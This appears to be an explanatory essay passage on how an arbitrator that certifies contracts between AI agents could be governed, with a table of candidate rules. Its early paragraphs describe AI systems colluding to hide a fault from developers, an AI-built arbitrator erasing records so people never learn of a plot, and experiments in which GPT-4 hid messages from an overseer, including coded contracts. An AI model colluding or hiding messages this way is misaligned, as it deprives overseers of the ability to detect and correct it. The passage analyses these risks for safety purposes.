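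People who oversee AI systems rely on a similar distrust among those systems. Many methods for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to check or challenge another, and they can fail if the systems cooperate. Suppose five AI systems could hide a serious fault from their developers, but only if all five stay silent. If each has an independent 10% chance of reporting the others, the fault stays hidden 59% of the time. If an arbitrator let them admit only systems with a 1% chance of reporting, it would stay hidden 95% of the time. Developers could try to restore the distrust by rewarding whichever system reports first, but an accurate arbitrator would take that reward into account when predicting which systems would stay silent.

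AI systems that were plotting together would have to reveal their plan to the arbitrator, however, and it could report the plan instead of helping them. If the arbitrator answers to people and reports what it learns, AI systems would have good reason not to bring it such a contract. But people might never learn of the plot if AI systems built the arbitrator for themselves, or if it deletes everything except its verdict so that rivals will agree to be examined without risking their trade secrets.

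Reading the contracts may not be enough either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes experiments from 2024 in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without being detected by an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. It succeeded more often when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Both the models and the overseers are now far more capable. Two agents with a private code could submit a contract that appears to be about weather data but means something else to them.

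### Which contracts to allow, and who may see them

The arbitrator's builders could adopt several rules, separately or together.

| Rule | Effect on threats | Effect on price fixing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify any contract | None | None | Makes every harmful commitment credible |
| Certify only what everyone named in the contract accepts | Stops open threats | None | Outsiders have no say |
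| Refuse contracts that harm any outsider | Stops those against outsiders | Stops it | Rules out much ordinary competition |
| Refuse contracts on an agreed list | Stops those on the list | Stops it if listed | Somebody has to write and update the list |
| Publish every contract | May deliver them to their targets | Lets customers object | Exposes legitimate secrets |
| Show every contract to a regulator | Lets the regulator stop them | Lets the regulator stop it | Agents have to accept the regulator |

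Requiring consent would be the easiest rule to apply, since the arbitrator would not have to decide what counts as harm. It would stop Alice's open threat, because Bob would not sign it, but it would not stop her contract with Carol or a contract that a victim signs under pressure. A ban on harm to outsiders would cover the contract with Carol, if the arbitrator found out whose files they were. But it would also block far too much, including the file exchange itself, because A and B would use each other's results to get ahead of a third company.

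Customers need to know about a cartel to resist it, so publishing commitments would help them. But it would also help agents that make threats, since a threat works only if its target knows about it. The arbitrator could publish trade agreements and keep threats private, but it would first have to distinguish the two.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends deciding what kinds of commitments AI systems may make and in which domains, and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. It also recognises that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no person can intervene, so human involvement would weaken some useful promises as well as threats. The survey favours developing shared norms and institutions, such as reputation systems based on agent identifiers. An agent could still earn a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from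 doing so and escape punishment.

A general ban, a list and a regulator all require agents to agree on what counts as harm, or on who decides it. The arbitrator was supposed to let agents trade without such agreement, so A and B could trade files even if only B wanted to ban agents from copying themselves. But if A asks the arbitrator to certify a contract with a third agent to produce a thousand copies of A, B may see this as an attack on everyone else. The arbitrator then takes a side whether it certifies the contract or refuses.

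Agents would have less to disagree about with an arbitrator than with an enforcer. An arbitrator that only refuses to certify contracts doesn't need a penalty that deters every kind of agent, and a short list of banned contracts is easier to agree on than a full set of laws. Most agents would probably accept a ban on certifying threats to destroy one another. They are less likely to agree about copying, price fixing or when a hard bargain becomes extortion, and an agent that expects to lose those arguments has less reason to join.
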